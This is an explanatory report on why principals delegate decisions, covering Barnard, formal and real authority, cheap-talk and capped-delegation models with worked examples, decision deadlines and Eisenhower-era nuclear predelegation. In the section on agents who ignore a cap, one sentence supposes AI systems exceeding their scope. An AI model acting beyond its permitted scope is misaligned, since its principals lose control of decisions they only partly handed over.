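# Why and when principals delegate decisions: lack of ability versus lack of authority

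## Delegation, authority and the two kinds of reason

Delegation means giving another person or body the right to make a decision. Shareholders leave the running of a company to its directors. A legislature leaves the writing of detailed rules to a regulator, whose head leaves much of that work to career staff. A patient leaves the details of an operation to the surgeon. The party who gives the right to decide is called the principal, and the party who receives it is called the agent. In their models, economists conventionally refer to the principal as "she" and the agent as "he". Either may be a person or an organisation, such as a parliament, and more recently the agent may also be an AI system.

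A principal may delegate a decision because she lacks the knowledge, time or attention to make it well. She may also delegate a decision she could make well, because deciding it herself would discourage the agent, because nobody would trust her choice, or because the decision was never hers to make. If she delegated because she knew too little, she can take the decision back once she has learned enough, but learning more gives her no reason to take it back if she delegated to keep the agent motivated.

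Marino, Matsusaka and Zabojnik (2019) consider incomplete the traditional view that decision rights belong with the people who have the relevant information. In their theory, the allocation of authority also depends on market conditions outside the organisation. In a national survey of organisations, they found that workers' autonomy was related to the cost of ending their employment. This finding suggests that information alone does not settle who decides, though it does not show any employer's reasons for delegating.

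### What delegation is, and what it is not

If a vineyard owner asks her cellar master when to pick the grapes and then sets the date herself, she has taken advice. If she tells him to pick on the twelfth, she has given an order. If she tells him to pick when he judges the grapes ready, she has delegated. If she sells him the vineyard, he picks when he likes, but he also keeps the wine and bears the loss of a bad year. Delegation transfers the right to decide to the agent but leaves most of the consequences with the principal. The principal therefore cares who the agent is and what he wants, while a seller who has been paid mostly has no need to.

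The standard definition of authority comes from the economist and political scientist Herbert Simon, whose *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship* (1951) compared two contracts. In a sales contract, the seller promises a particular thing for a price, while in an employment contract, the worker makes a much vaguer promise to do what the boss later picks. The boss exercises authority over the worker if he permits her to select x, the specific actions he performs on the job. In general, he will permit this only if x stays within a given set of actions, which Simon called the worker's "area of acceptance". For example, a clerk lets his employer choose which letters he types, but not whom he marries.

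Delegation reverses this arrangement. The boss, who could have selected x, lets the worker select it, usually within limits. The worker's discretion is the set of options from which he is free to choose. It limits his choice just as the area of acceptance limits what the boss can order.

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, "the right to decide", from real authority, which is effective control over decisions. A principal with formal authority can always reverse her subordinate. But if he knows much more than she does and wants roughly what she wants, she does better to approve whatever he proposes, since her own choice would probably be worse. Aghion and Tirole call this rubber-stamping and see it at every level of a company: shareholders have little control over the board, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives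 often approve their divisions' projects with little scrutiny. They also give the example of an outside member of a thesis jury who first becomes involved when the finished thesis arrives, when she can do little but accept it.

A subordinate can therefore gain real authority without anyone delegating it. Delegation in the strict sense transfers formal authority. Aghion and Tirole's model uses a very strict version, in which the agent who has received a decision "cannot be overruled by the principal". For example, an employee's contract might give him an irrevocable right to make that particular choice.

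Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999), in *Informal Authority in Organizations*, argue that a boss cannot transfer formal authority to a subordinate within a firm, even by contract, because she can always overturn the subordinate's decisions. She can promise not to interfere, but the promise holds only while keeping it is in her interest, typically because the two will go on dealing with each other. Economists call this kind of understanding a relational contract.

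The two positions fit different settings. A sales director who tells her staff that discounts are up to them has made a promise of the kind Baker and colleagues describe, and her staff know it is only a promise. A right that comes from a corporate charter, a statute or a contract between two companies is much harder to take back, so Aghion and Tirole's definition fits better there. They also describe an intermediate case, contingent delegation, in which the agent may start without asking and the principal can stop him afterwards, but only at a high cost. Impeaching a president is one of their examples. "Delegation" here covers the whole range, so how firmly the agent holds the decision has to be established separately in each case.

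### Barnard's advice to executives

In *The Functions of the Executive* (1938), Chester Barnard, an American telephone executive, gave an early statement of the less obvious reasons for leaving a decision to somebody else. *The basic theoretical contribution of Chester I. Barnard to contemporary administrative thought* (Donnelly, 1966) traces the book to eight lectures Barnard gave at the Lowell Institute in Boston in 1937, and notes that senior managers had rarely concerned themselves with the theory of their own work.

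Barnard thought that much of the art of executive decision lay in not deciding. He advised executives not to decide questions that are not yet pertinent, not to decide too early, and not to make decisions that they cannot put into effect or that others should make. He argued that leaving decisions to the people who should make them preserves morale, develops competence, establishes responsibility and preserves authority.

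None of Barnard's four grounds for leaving alone "decisions that others should make" is that the executive would choose badly, though the phrase could be read as covering cases in which the others know more. Suppose a plant manager knows which of two lathes her foreman ought to buy. Even if she picks the better one for him, he learns that his choices count only when she has no view of her own. He also gets no practice in choosing, and if the lathe breaks down he can fairly say that it was not his idea. The ground of authority is the hardest to interpret, but one plausible reading is that the foreman loses standing with his crew once they see that she makes the real decisions.

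When a manager delegates on the ground of competence, she lets the foreman choose so that he will learn. This reason concerns the foreman's future ability, not any lack of ability in the manager. From here on, "lack of ability" always means the superior's.

Barnard drew on his working experience and offered no measurements. Donnelly, who admired Barnard, records that an early reviewer, Burleigh Gardner, found the book "hardly more than a general and summary statement". The four grounds are therefore best taken as hypotheses from a well-placed observer. Economists later modeled some of them, and experimenters have since tested a few.

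In 1961, the year he died, Barnard said he regretted having put so much weight on authority, which he now regarded as a secondary subject. If he still had the energy, he said, he would turn to responsibility and ask why delegation must come before any question of authority. 飯野's *バーナードにおける責任と権威について*, a Japanese article on responsibility and authority in Barnard's thought, quotes the remark from W. B. Wolf's published conversations with him. The order he proposed has some merit, because it is hard to say whether a foreman has authority over the purchase of lathes until one knows what the manager delegated to him and on what terms.

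### A test for sorting the reasons

This report uses its own test to tell the two reasons apart. Suppose that when the decision is due, the superior knows everything the agent knows and has time to act on it. If she should still leave the decision to him, the reason for delegating is lack of authority. If not, the reason is lack of ability, because she lacked only knowledge or time.

Lack of authority has two senses that are easily confused. Sometimes the superior has the right to decide but does better not to use it. Many employers could decide what their staff wear, and some would choose well, but they don't. Aghion and Tirole argue that such choices matter a good deal to employees and little to the firm, so an employer who leaves them to employees can pay a lower wage or claim authority over something else. In other cases the superior does not have that right. An employer who tells her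 staff they may vote as they please in a general election has delegated nothing, because she never had the right to decide how they vote.

The "should" in the test therefore differs between the two cases. With the dress code, it is a matter of prudence for the employer. She may change her mind, and it is often difficult to stop her from doing so at the wrong moment. With the election, it is a matter of entitlement, regardless of what would be prudent for her.

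The test supposes that the superior is fully informed on one occasion, not that she always will be. The distinction matters because Aghion and Tirole predict that a principal will keep the decisions on matters she knows very well from long experience, such as a company's "core competencies". She hardly needs the agent to find things out, so she loses little by discouraging him. The harder case is a superior who usually knows less than her agent but this once has found out just as much. She would gain at that moment by overruling him, but whether she should depends on what he and his colleagues will then expect the next time. The test has to take those expectations into account, or it would miss most of what Barnard had in mind.

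The test also sorts reasons, and a real delegation often rests on several. When the answer is that she should still leave the decision to him, her lack of authority would be enough by itself, but she may also lack knowledge and time. To find out, one has to reverse the supposition and ask whether she would still want to delegate if her knowledge and available time stayed as they are, but she had every right to decide and nobody would be discouraged or distrustful if she did.

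### Four cases

A chain of hardware shops lets each branch manager set his own prices because he knows what the rival across the road charges for paint, and the sales director at head office does not. The director delegates here for lack of ability. If she had the same figures every morning and the time to go through them, she would set the prices herself, and might do it better, since she would also notice when a discount in one town draws customers away from the branch in the next. The reason would no longer be purely lack of ability if the manager checked his rival's prices only because he could set his own. The director would then lose some of the information she relied on if she took over pricing, and the need to keep up a subordinate's effort is a reason that falls under authority.

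A surgeon taking out a patient's appendix finds a growth on her bowel and must choose between removing it now and closing the wound. The patient is the principal, but she is unconscious, so even if she were a surgeon herself she could neither see the growth nor say anything about it. If she were awake, knew everything the surgeon knew and had an hour to think, the choice would be hers, and few people would think it sensible for her to leave it to him anyway. This is therefore also a case of lack of ability, although the patient lacks it far more completely than a sales director does. She can still exercise her right to decide by setting limits beforehand, for example by refusing consent to a particular procedure, and the surgeon has discretion only within those limits.

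The answer is different for a central bank's interest rate. Governments do rely on the bank's economists, but a finance minister could quickly get the same forecasts, and if she lacked only expertise, she could take the bank's advice and announce the rate herself. The usual argument for leaving the rate to the bank is that firms and unions would not believe a minister who promised low inflation, because cutting interest rates before an election is so tempting. That argument would hold even if the minister had full knowledge and ample time. The reason for delegating is therefore lack of authority, in the sense that the government has the right to set the rate but does better not to use it. If a statute makes the delegation firm enough, the next finance minister may have no right over the rate at all, unless she can persuade the legislature to change the law.

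In the remaining case, the principal is able to make the decision but lacks the authority. A justice minister may be under pressure from the newspapers to have a banker prosecuted, in a country whose law gives such decisions to an independent prosecutor. She may have read the whole file and spent twenty years as a prosecutor, and a better one than the current prosecutor, but she must still leave the decision to him. When she tells the newspapers so, she is describing the law, not delegating. The opposite difficulty arises when the law gives a minister a decision that she would like someone else to make. Cornerstone Barristers, an English chambers, cite a judgment in which Willis J found that a minister had so restricted his own discretion that "it was not he who made the decision for which Parliament made him responsible".

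## When the superior lacks the agent's knowledge

The most familiar reason for delegating a decision is that the agent knows more about it than the superior does. The standard argument comes from a debate among economists in the 1940s over whether a central planning board could run an economy as well as markets did. Hayek (1945) argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that no board could ever have the knowledge it would need.

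Hayek granted that a group of well-chosen experts might have the best scientific knowledge, but he thought they would still lack knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". For example, someone at the docks knows that a steamer is about to leave half empty, and an estate agent knows which house will soon come up for sale. Planners could ask for reports, but these would arrive as statistics, which lump together things that differ in place and quality. The total empty cargo space in a country's ports doesn't help a merchant who wants to send timber north on Thursday. Because such circumstances keep changing, Hayek concluded that planners must leave the decisions that depend on them to the "man on the spot".

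Hayek also saw that this man knows his own surroundings but very little about the rest of the economy. In a market he can make up for this by watching prices. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and the people who use it economise without having to know why. Inside a firm, a branch manager often has no such price from which to learn what his discounts cost the branch in the next town, so Hayek's argument applies only partly to firms.

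### Moving the knowledge or moving the decision

Jensen and Meckling (1992), in *Specific and General Knowledge, and Organizational Structure*, applied Hayek's argument to the firm. They complained that he had presumed that decisions would end up with the people who know most and that those people would make them well. There is some reason to expect both in a market, where a trader who knows how to fill a half-empty steamer can buy the space and then gains or loses by what he does with it. An employee cannot buy or sell the right to make a decision, so managers have to decide who gets which decisions and give those people a reason to decide well.

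Jensen and Meckling call knowledge "specific" if it is hard to pass from one person to another and "general" if it is easy to pass on. Knowledge of prices and quantities is general, while familiarity with the quirks of one machine is specific. A firm can transfer knowledge to the person who makes the decision, or delegate the decision to someone who already has the knowledge. Knowledge is transferred only when the recipient understands it well enough to act on it, so buying a physics book is not enough.

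The cost of moving knowledge is easy to underestimate, because nobody can tell beforehand which fact will matter. Suppose a delivery fails because the back gate of a warehouse sticks in wet weather. The storeman could have told head office about the gate in one sentence. But to be sure of doing so in time, he would have had to pass on every similar fact he knew, and head office would never have used most of them. Jensen and Meckling argue that the cost of moving knowledge should include the cost of passing on all these facts.

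Jensen and Meckling then imagine moving a decision down from the chief executive, one level at a time. As it gets closer to the person with the specific knowledge, the firm loses less from poor information but more because this person has aims of his own. They assume that this second loss grows faster with every level. They call it agency cost, and they include in it what the firm spends on supervision and incentives. The best level for the decision is the one at which moving it down another step would add as much in agency cost as it would save in losses from poor information. Even at that level, poor information and conflicting aims will each cause some bad decisions, so an occasional bad choice by a branch manager does not prove that head office should have decided instead.

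Specific knowledge is sometimes held at the top of a firm. The chief financial officer, for example, probably knows more than anyone else in the firm about how it should borrow. Better information technology can move decisions up or down, depending on whose knowledge it makes easier to transfer. Jensen and Meckling mention Mrs. Fields' Cookies, whose headquarters used new systems to follow its shops closely and send them directions, sometimes hour by hour. At the department store chain J.C. Penney, closed-circuit television let central buyers in New York show their goods to store managers, who could then choose stock to suit local tastes.

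This account explains delegation well when the agent's knowledge is hard to put into words, but often it is not. A branch manager can say in one sentence how much he expects to sell, yet his superior may not be able to rely on what he says.

### Why the superior cannot simply ask

Suppose the sales director of the hardware chain has to decide how much garden furniture a branch should stock for the summer. Stock is measured on a scale where 1 is the largest amount that could be right for the branch. The director considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely to be right. The branch manager knows the right amount, but he likes full shelves and always wants a fixed amount b more. Both of them know this bias, b. Each loses the square of the distance between the actual stock and the stock he or she wants, so doubling that distance quadruples the loss.

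If the director decides without knowing the right amount, she orders 0.5, the average of the possible amounts. Her expected loss is then 1/12, or about 0.083.

She could ask the manager instead. Suppose that b is 0.1 and the right amount is 0.4. If she believes whatever he tells her, he will say 0.5, because that is the amount he wants. If she expects this and subtracts 0.1 from his figure, he will add 0.2 to the right amount instead. No exact figure from him can be credible, even though they want nearly the same thing.

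In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Sobel and Crawford (1982) worked out what a biased adviser can still convey. They looked for equilibria, patterns of behaviour in which neither party would gain by acting differently, and found that in every one the adviser in effect reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in. Kono and Kandori (2021) found and corrected mistakes in the proof that such equilibria exist, but the theorem stands.

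With b at 0.1, the manager can credibly tell the director whether the right amount is below or above 0.3. She then orders the middle of whichever range he names, either 0.15 or 0.65. A manager whose branch needs exactly 0.3 would like 0.4, which is halfway between the two orders, so he is indifferent between them. Managers who need less prefer 0.15 and those who need more prefer 0.65, so they all tell the truth. This would not work if the dividing line were at 0.5. The director would then order 0.25 or 0.75, and a manager whose branch needed 0.45 would want 0.55. That is closer to 0.75, so he would claim to need more than 0.5.

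The same reasoning shows that each range must be longer than the one below it by 4b. At b = 0.1, the ranges have lengths 0.3 and 0.7. A third range would not fit, because even if the lowest had almost no length, the other two would need about 0.4 and 0.8. The director's expected loss is the sum of the cubed lengths divided by 12, or about 0.031. This is less than half her loss without advice, but she still has only a very rough idea of what the branch needs.

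This hurts the manager too. His expected loss is 0.041, and it would be smaller if he could make the director believe him. Sobel and Crawford show, under some further assumptions, that before the adviser learns the truth, both parties prefer the equilibrium with the most ranges, and that in this equilibrium the decision-maker does better when the two parties' aims are closer. In the standard example, a smaller bias allows more ranges. Once the bias b reaches 0.25, even two ranges are impossible, and the director learns nothing by asking the manager.

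If the director gathers some information herself to keep the manager honest, the manager's reports can become less informative. Moreno de Barreda (2010) finds this effect in *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information*, using a model in which the decision-maker has imperfect information of her own.

### Handing the decision over

If the director lets the manager place the order, he always orders b too much, so her loss is b squared. At b = 0.1 that is 0.010, about a third of her loss when she places the order herself using the best advice he can give. Delegating replaces her large errors in both directions with a small, constant one.

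Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, shows more generally that a principal prefers delegating to a better-informed agent over taking his advice, as long as their conflict is not too large relative to her uncertainty about the circumstances. In the standard example, where b is the agent's bias, her expected loss is b² if she delegates and b² + 1/48 if she relies on advice that distinguishes two ranges. Advice that distinguishes more ranges is also worse than delegation, so whenever the agent's advice is worth having, the principal does better to let him decide.

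The superior may do better to let the agent decide even when his advice is worthless. When b is between 0.25 and about 0.289, he can tell her nothing credible, but her loss from delegating, b squared, is still less than the 0.083 she loses by deciding blind. At b = 0.3, her loss from delegating is 0.090, so she should keep the decision if she must either keep all of it or give all of it away.

Whether the director should delegate depends on how little she knows as well as on how biased the manager is. If the right stock could lie anywhere from 0 to 2, deciding without his knowledge would give her an expected loss of 0.333, while delegating to a manager with a bias of 0.3 would still give her a loss of only 0.090. She might sensibly order paint herself, because its sales hardly change from year to year, and leave a new line of heat pumps to the same manager.

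This pattern does not hold when the director can only accept or reject a project, because she cannot make fine adjustments to what the manager recommends. *Accept or Reject* finds that, for such a choice, informative advice leads to the same outcome as delegation if the principal has no information of her own. Deimen and Szalay reach a similar result with endogenous information, where the model also explains what the informed party finds out.

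A third person can also change whether the principal does better to delegate or to keep the decision. Dessein describes cases in which the principal does best to delegate to an intermediary. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* considers a minister who keeps the decision but hears a junior official only through a senior one with the opposite bias. Because the senior official filters the reports, the junior is more willing to reveal what he knows, and for some degrees of conflict the minister does better than she would by delegating. Dessein's result therefore applies when the alternative to delegating is asking the agent directly, and a superior who can find a suitable go-between may not need to give up the decision.

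#### Why she cannot promise to follow his advice

A more basic objection is that the director could get exactly what delegation gives her, without delegating, if she could commit herself in advance. She would tell the manager to report the right amount and promise to order b more. He would then have no reason to lie, since the truth would get him exactly the stock he wants. Mookherjee (2009), in *Incentives in Hierarchies*, explains that this holds for organisations in general, by a theorem called the Revelation Principle. A single head office could achieve anything that a hierarchy of managers can, by collecting everyone's reports and sending out instructions. To show that delegation brings any benefit, economists have to drop one of the theorem's assumptions, for example by supposing that the principal cannot fully commit herself, or that communication or complicated contracts are costly.

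In the stock example, the director cannot commit to ordering the 0.5 she promised when the manager reports 0.4, because she then knows that 0.4 is right. The manager foresees this and exaggerates. Delegation solves this only if it binds her more firmly than her promise would have, for instance because his order goes straight to the supplier. If she sees the order first, she can work out the right amount from it and correct it, and he will start to exaggerate again. Baker and colleagues' doubt about whether a boss can ever really give a decision away therefore matters even when the only reason for delegating is knowledge. The director still delegates for lack of ability, because if she knew the right amount from the start, she would order it herself.

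#### Keeping a veto

Many superiors prefer to let the agent propose a decision while they keep the right to veto it. Dessein finds that keeping a veto typically leaves the principal worse off, unless the conflict is extreme. To see how a veto could hurt her even if she never needs to use it, suppose the director may either accept the manager's order or replace it with the standard order of 0.5.

With b at 0.1, a manager whose branch needs 0.55 would like to order 0.65. If the director assumed that the manager was ordering the preferred amount, she would infer that the branch needs 0.55 and refuse, because the standard order of 0.5 is closer to that than 0.65 is. The manager therefore has to exaggerate to get more than 0.5, and the director has to be suspicious of orders slightly above 0.5. In one equilibrium, every branch that needs between 0.6 and 0.8 orders 0.9, and every branch that needs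 between 0.4 and 0.6 ends up with 0.5. The director loses about 0.015 on average, 50% more than she would without the veto. At b = 0.3, she loses about 0.069 in a similar equilibrium, which is less than she would lose by deciding without the manager's information or by letting the manager decide, so the veto is worth keeping there.

Economists disagree about how far this result extends. Marino (2007), in *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication*, argues that it fails in what he considers a reasonable model of the two rules. The dispute probably means that a veto has a disadvantage for the superior, and that its size depends on how much agents will distort their proposals to get past the veto.

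### Limiting the agent's choice

The director can also let the manager choose but forbid some choices. Bengt Holmström began the economic study of such limits. Anesi and Seidmann (2009), in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, set out his solution for the case in which the right decision is uniformly distributed and losses are quadratic. The principal should let the agent choose anything up to a cap, which is 1 - b in the standard example. The director needs no lower limit, because the manager never wants too little.

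With a bias of 0.3, the cap is 0.7. Branches that need up to 0.4 order 0.3 too much, as they would without a cap. All the others order 0.7. Their needs range from 0.4 to 1 and average 0.7, so the director would also order 0.7 if she knew only that a branch needed more than 0.4. This is why the cap should be 1 - b. If it were higher, she would know that the branches ordering the maximum needed less than the cap on average, and she would want to lower it.

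The manager can order what he wants for a share 1 - 2b of the possible needs, and the director's loss is b² for each of these. The remaining needs lie within b of the cap on either side, and together they add (2/3)b³. The director's total loss is therefore b² - (4/3)b³, which is 0.0087 at b = 0.1 and 0.054 at b = 0.3.

| What the director does | Her expected loss at b = 0.1 | Her expected loss at b = 0.3 |
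|---|---|---|
| Decides blind | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Asks for advice, then decides | 0.031 | 0.083 |
| Lets the manager propose and keeps a veto | 0.015 | 0.069 |
| Lets the manager decide freely | 0.010 | 0.090 |
| Lets the manager decide up to a cap of 1 - b | 0.0087 | 0.054 |

At b = 0.1 the cap hardly matters. At b = 0.3 it reverses the earlier conclusion that the director should keep the decision, because that conclusion assumed she had to delegate all of it or none. The cap falls as the bias grows, and at b = 0.5 it reaches 0.5. The manager never wants less than that, so he always orders 0.5 and has no real choice. Anesi and Seidmann credit Nahum Melumad and Toshiyuki Shibano with showing that, without payments to the agent, no other arrangement would serve the principal better than the best set of permitted choices. A director who could pay the manager to order less than he wants might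 do better.

Firms similarly limit discretion through budgets. Jensen and Meckling point out that a manager given a total sum to spend can use his knowledge to replace one input with another, while a budget that fixes every line forbids this. They think the stricter budget can still be right if his superiors have the knowledge needed for those replacements, for example because one department's savings cause trouble for another.

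### When the director misjudges the manager

The calculation of the cap assumes that the director knows the manager's bias, but she probably has only a rough idea of it. Suppose she takes b to be 0.1 and sets the cap at 0.9, when b is really 0.3. She then loses about 0.063, compared with 0.054 under the right cap and 0.083 if she had decided herself without the manager's information. If she makes the opposite mistake and sets a cap of 0.7 for a manager with a bias of 0.1, she loses about 0.015, and would have done better to set no cap. Both mistakes lose her less than refusing to delegate would. Getting the direction of the bias wrong is more serious, because a cap does not restrain a manager who hates unsold stock and always orders too little.

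The bias may also change with the circumstances. Espitia (2026), in *Confidence and Organizations*, gives the example of a manager who sets a subordinate's reward. He may largely agree with the chief executive when the subordinate has done well, yet be reluctant to punish bad work. Espitia finds that hiring a manager who reads too much into the evidence can then be better than hiring one who reads it correctly, because his overreaction makes up for his reluctance. If the conflict is the same whatever the evidence shows, the manager who reads it correctly is best. In other cases the best manager would hardly respond to evidence at all, and Espitia notes that the organisation can then keep the decision rather than delegate it.

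The agent who knows most is not always the best one to choose. Anesi and Seidmann compare an expert with an "amateur", an agent who has the same bias but cannot tell certain circumstances apart. They find that over an intermediate range of bias the principal can do better with an amateur, including in Holmström's model. In the stock example, let b be 0.1 and suppose the manager cannot distinguish between needs below 0.2. When the need is that small, he expects it to be 0.1 on average and would like to order 0.2. The director permits an order of 0.1 or any order from 0.3 to 0.9. Since 0.1 and 0.3 suit him equally well, he is willing to order 0.1, which is what she wants. Her total loss is about 0.0073, compared with 0.0087 for a capped expert. An expert given the same choices would order 0.3 whenever he knew that the need was between 0.1 and 0.2. The gain from using an amateur is small, and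 it depends on which circumstances he cannot tell apart.

A simple cap also suits only some kinds of decision. Anesi and Seidmann find that when the number of possible circumstances is limited, the principal generally has to rule out some choices in the middle as well as at the top. In their example, jurors who are unsure whether a defendant committed murder may be tempted to compromise on manslaughter, even if they are certain that he did not commit manslaughter. The judge therefore instructs them to convict on a charge only if they agree that he committed that particular offence. As the number of possible circumstances grows, the best set of permitted choices approaches Holmström's, so a cap remains a good guide for decisions that can take almost any value, such as how much stock to order.

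### When the director cannot say what is likely

The director also assumed that every right amount from 0 to 1 was equally likely. She might have good grounds for this after twenty summers of sales figures, but not if the branch is in a country where the chain has never traded. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption. Its principal knows the range of possible circumstances but nothing about how likely each is, so she looks for the rule that minimizes her loss in the worst circumstance.

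This changes the comparison at b = 0.3. If the director orders 0.5 herself, she loses 0.25 when the branch turns out to need 0 or 1, whereas she never loses more than 0.090 if she lets the manager decide. He and colleagues show that, among rules that don't use randomization, full delegation is best when the bias is at most 0.5. Above that, she should fix the decision herself. So the director who kept the decision because she trusted her estimate of what was likely should delegate once she stops trusting that estimate.

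But she need not give up the cap. Under a cap of 1 - b, the stock is never further than b from the right amount, whatever the branch needs, so her worst loss is b squared, the same as without the cap. If all amounts are in fact equally likely, the cap also lowers her average loss.

He et al. find that the director can do slightly better by setting some limits at random. Their best rule always permits one low default order, always forbids the orders just above it, and sometimes permits a range of larger orders with randomly drawn limits. At b = 0.3, the default is about 0.285 and the forbidden gap runs up to about 0.315. A manager whose branch needs nothing would like to order 0.3, but that is forbidden, so he orders the default. Because the limits are random, no single circumstance is consistently bad for the director, and her worst loss falls from 0.090 to about 0.081. At b = 0.1, the improvement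 is only about a millionth.

He and colleagues compare this rule to the way companies approve investments, where a project keeps its routine budget until it clears a hurdle, then gets a much larger one. The comparison is suggestive, but companies could have hurdles for many other reasons, and few of them set budget limits at random. The more practical finding may be that the rule stays optimal when the principal is also unsure of the bias, provided she knows an upper bound for it. A director who knows only that the manager's bias is below 0.3 can use the rule for 0.3 and keep the same guarantee. The guarantee is cautious because it gives full weight to circumstances she might think very unlikely.

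### When the agent ignores the cap

All these calculations assume that the manager obeys the cap. Jensen and Meckling do not assume obedience. They argue that a firm that divides up decision rights must also measure how people use them, and reward or punish them accordingly. They add that such systems generally will not make agents behave exactly as the chief executive wishes. AI systems that exceed their scope pose the same difficulty, which a later section discusses.

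A cap is at least easy to check, because the director only has to know whether the order was above 0.7, not what the branch needed. The value of checking depends on the bias. At b = 0.1, her loss is just 0.0013 greater when the manager ignores the cap than when he obeys it, so she could reasonably skip the check. At b = 0.3, the difference is 0.036, and if he ignores the cap every time, she would have done better to decide without his information.

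At b = 0.3, the director would still do better to delegate with a cap than to decide without knowing what the manager needs, even if he ignored the cap up to about four in five times that he wanted to exceed it. This assumes that he is no more likely to ignore it when he needs little than when he needs a lot, and it leaves out the time she spends looking through the orders.

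## When the superior lacks time or attention

A superior may know as much as her agent, or more, and still be unable to use what she knows. The decision may be due before she can study it, or nobody may be able to reach her. She may also face too many decisions to attend to them all. In each case the reason for delegating is lack of ability, since she would decide for herself if she had the time. The remedies differ. If she only needs longer to check a decision, she can sometimes review it afterwards. If nobody can reach her, she has to give instructions in advance. If she has too many decisions, she has to choose which ones to see.

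### When the decision falls due too soon

Aghion and Tirole model a superior who can check a proposal before approving it, but loses money while she checks. Suppose a buyer at the hardware chain proposes a window display for a heatwave that forecasters expect to last T days. The best possible display would earn an extra £1,000 a day. The buyer has favourite suppliers, so the display he likes best earns on average only a share alpha of that. Alpha, or congruence, is the share of her best outcome that a principal can expect when the agent gets his favourite option. The sales director can put up his display at once, or first try to work out which display is best. She chooses a stopping time S, when she will approve his proposal if she still hasn't found the best display.

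To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that she is equally likely to find the answer at every moment, at a rate of h a day, and that she values later profits as much as earlier ones. Aghion and Tirole's own equation is more general. It discounts later profits and allows the search to become less productive as it goes on. In the simplified version, the best stopping time is

S = T − alpha / ((1 − alpha)h),

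or zero if the formula gives a negative number. While she looks, she gives up what the buyer's display would have earned, which is alpha times £1,000 a day. In return, she has a chance h a day of finding a better display, which would earn (1 − alpha) times £1,000 more on each remaining day. The gain shrinks as the heatwave runs out, and she should stop looking when it no longer covers the cost.

With alpha at 0.5 and h at 0.5 a day, that point comes two days before the heatwave ends. In a ten-day heatwave she checks for up to eight days, which gives her a 98% chance of finding the answer. In a three-day heatwave she checks for at most one day and has a 39% chance. If the heatwave will last two days or less, she approves the display unchecked. Being able to check raises her expected earnings from £5,000 to about £8,020 over ten days, but only from £1,500 to about £1,610 over three. She also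 checks less when she trusts the buyer more. In a ten-day heatwave, she would check for at most two days if alpha were 0.8, and not at all if it were above about 0.83.

The director in this model never formally delegates. She keeps the right to choose the display, but the buyer gains real authority because she runs out of time to use that right. If every heatwave were short, she could formally give him the decision and lose nothing. Aghion and Tirole mention Wal-Mart when discussing the observation that firms have decentralised because they had to adapt quickly to what customers wanted. Software that has to act within milliseconds is an extreme case of a short horizon.

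A buyer who understands the director's position can exploit it by waiting. If he proposes a poor display on the first day of a ten-day heatwave, she will almost certainly find a better one, but if he waits until the ninth day, she will approve it without looking. Aghion and Tirole raise this possibility but do not model it fully. They add that the superior might grow suspicious of late proposals and examine them more closely, which would reduce the advantage of waiting.

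Urgency can also flatten a hierarchy. *Coordination and delay in hierarchies* (Patacconi, 2009) models firms in which superiors spend time coordinating subordinates to keep them from duplicating each other's work. When specialisation brings substantial returns, greater urgency tends to lead to fewer levels and more subordinates per superior.

### When nobody can reach her

In the 1950s, American planners had to consider that a Soviet attack on Washington might kill the President before he could order a response. President Eisenhower therefore authorised commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons in certain emergencies, a practice known as predelegation. In late 1956 he approved instructions for air defence forces to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking the United States, and in late 1959 he approved broader instructions for a few top commanders. *First Documented Evidence That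 U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998), published by the National Security Archive, a private documentation centre that obtained many of the papers, describes two situations in early drafts of his guidelines. These were an attack by sea or air that left no time to consult the President, and enemy attacks that prevented him from deciding at all.

Officials put many limits on commanders' advance authority to use nuclear weapons. *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons* (Wellerstein, 2020) describes a February 1957 draft that ruled out using the weapons against minor attacks, restricted their size and number to what was necessary, and required commanders to report any use to the President immediately. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use* (Burr, 2001) shows that the later instructions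 listed the kinds of major attack that would justify a nuclear response, including conventional attacks on large American forces abroad. The authority lasted only until the commander could communicate with the President or whoever was acting in his place. Eisenhower tightened the wording himself and wanted only six or seven commanders to read the instructions.

Later papers from the National Security Archive describe further limits. After a Soviet strategic attack, a senior commander had to make every effort to consult the President first, as far as he could without losing his command. If Soviet forces attacked American troops overseas and he could not reach the President, he could strike the attackers, but he could not automatically attack Soviet territory unless the United States was also under attack. Eisenhower did not want commanders to pass their authority down without his specific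 approval. Commanders did not have to consult anyone before attacking incoming bombers or submarines that were about to fire. Eisenhower considered using the weapons at a distance from civilians "a very much less serious matter".

Two senior officials objected that a commander cut off from the President might make a terrible mistake. In January 1961, President Kennedy's aide McGeorge Bundy warned him that a subordinate facing a large Russian military action might start a nuclear war on his own initiative. Two years later the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, worried that a commander might take an accidental explosion for an all-out attack, and concluded that only the President should decide to launch. Kennedy nevertheless let the instructions stand, and in March 1964 McNamara recommended that President Johnson approve an updated version.

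McNamara's worry applies to delegation generally. An agent who cannot reach his superior may also not know what has happened, because the news would have come over the same broken lines. The superior's lack of ability then justifies letting someone else decide only if that person still knows enough to do so. Eisenhower recognised this difficulty when he insisted that a commander must know "in fact" that a nuclear attack had occurred on the continental United States.

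Instructions given in advance can also leave the agent too little discretion. Burr (2012), in *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*, reports that until 1968 the standing orders called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the President died or disappeared during an attack. The orders applied whichever country had attacked, and even if the attack was conventional or accidental, so they made little use of what a surviving commander might know about it. In October 1968 Johnson's advisers unanimously recommended a change, and his national security adviser, Walt Rostow, told him the existing orders were "dangerous". The new instructions let commanders choose a limited response against the appropriate country, but required them to answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons.

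Armies face a less extreme version of this problem whenever events move faster than messages. The American army's field regulations of 1905 advised officers to avoid detailed instructions if the situation might change before an order arrived, and instead to stress the objective and leave the means open. The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019) traces this approach to Prussian reformers of the nineteenth century. Under it, a commander gives subordinates a goal, the resources to reach it and a time frame, and they decide how to proceed.

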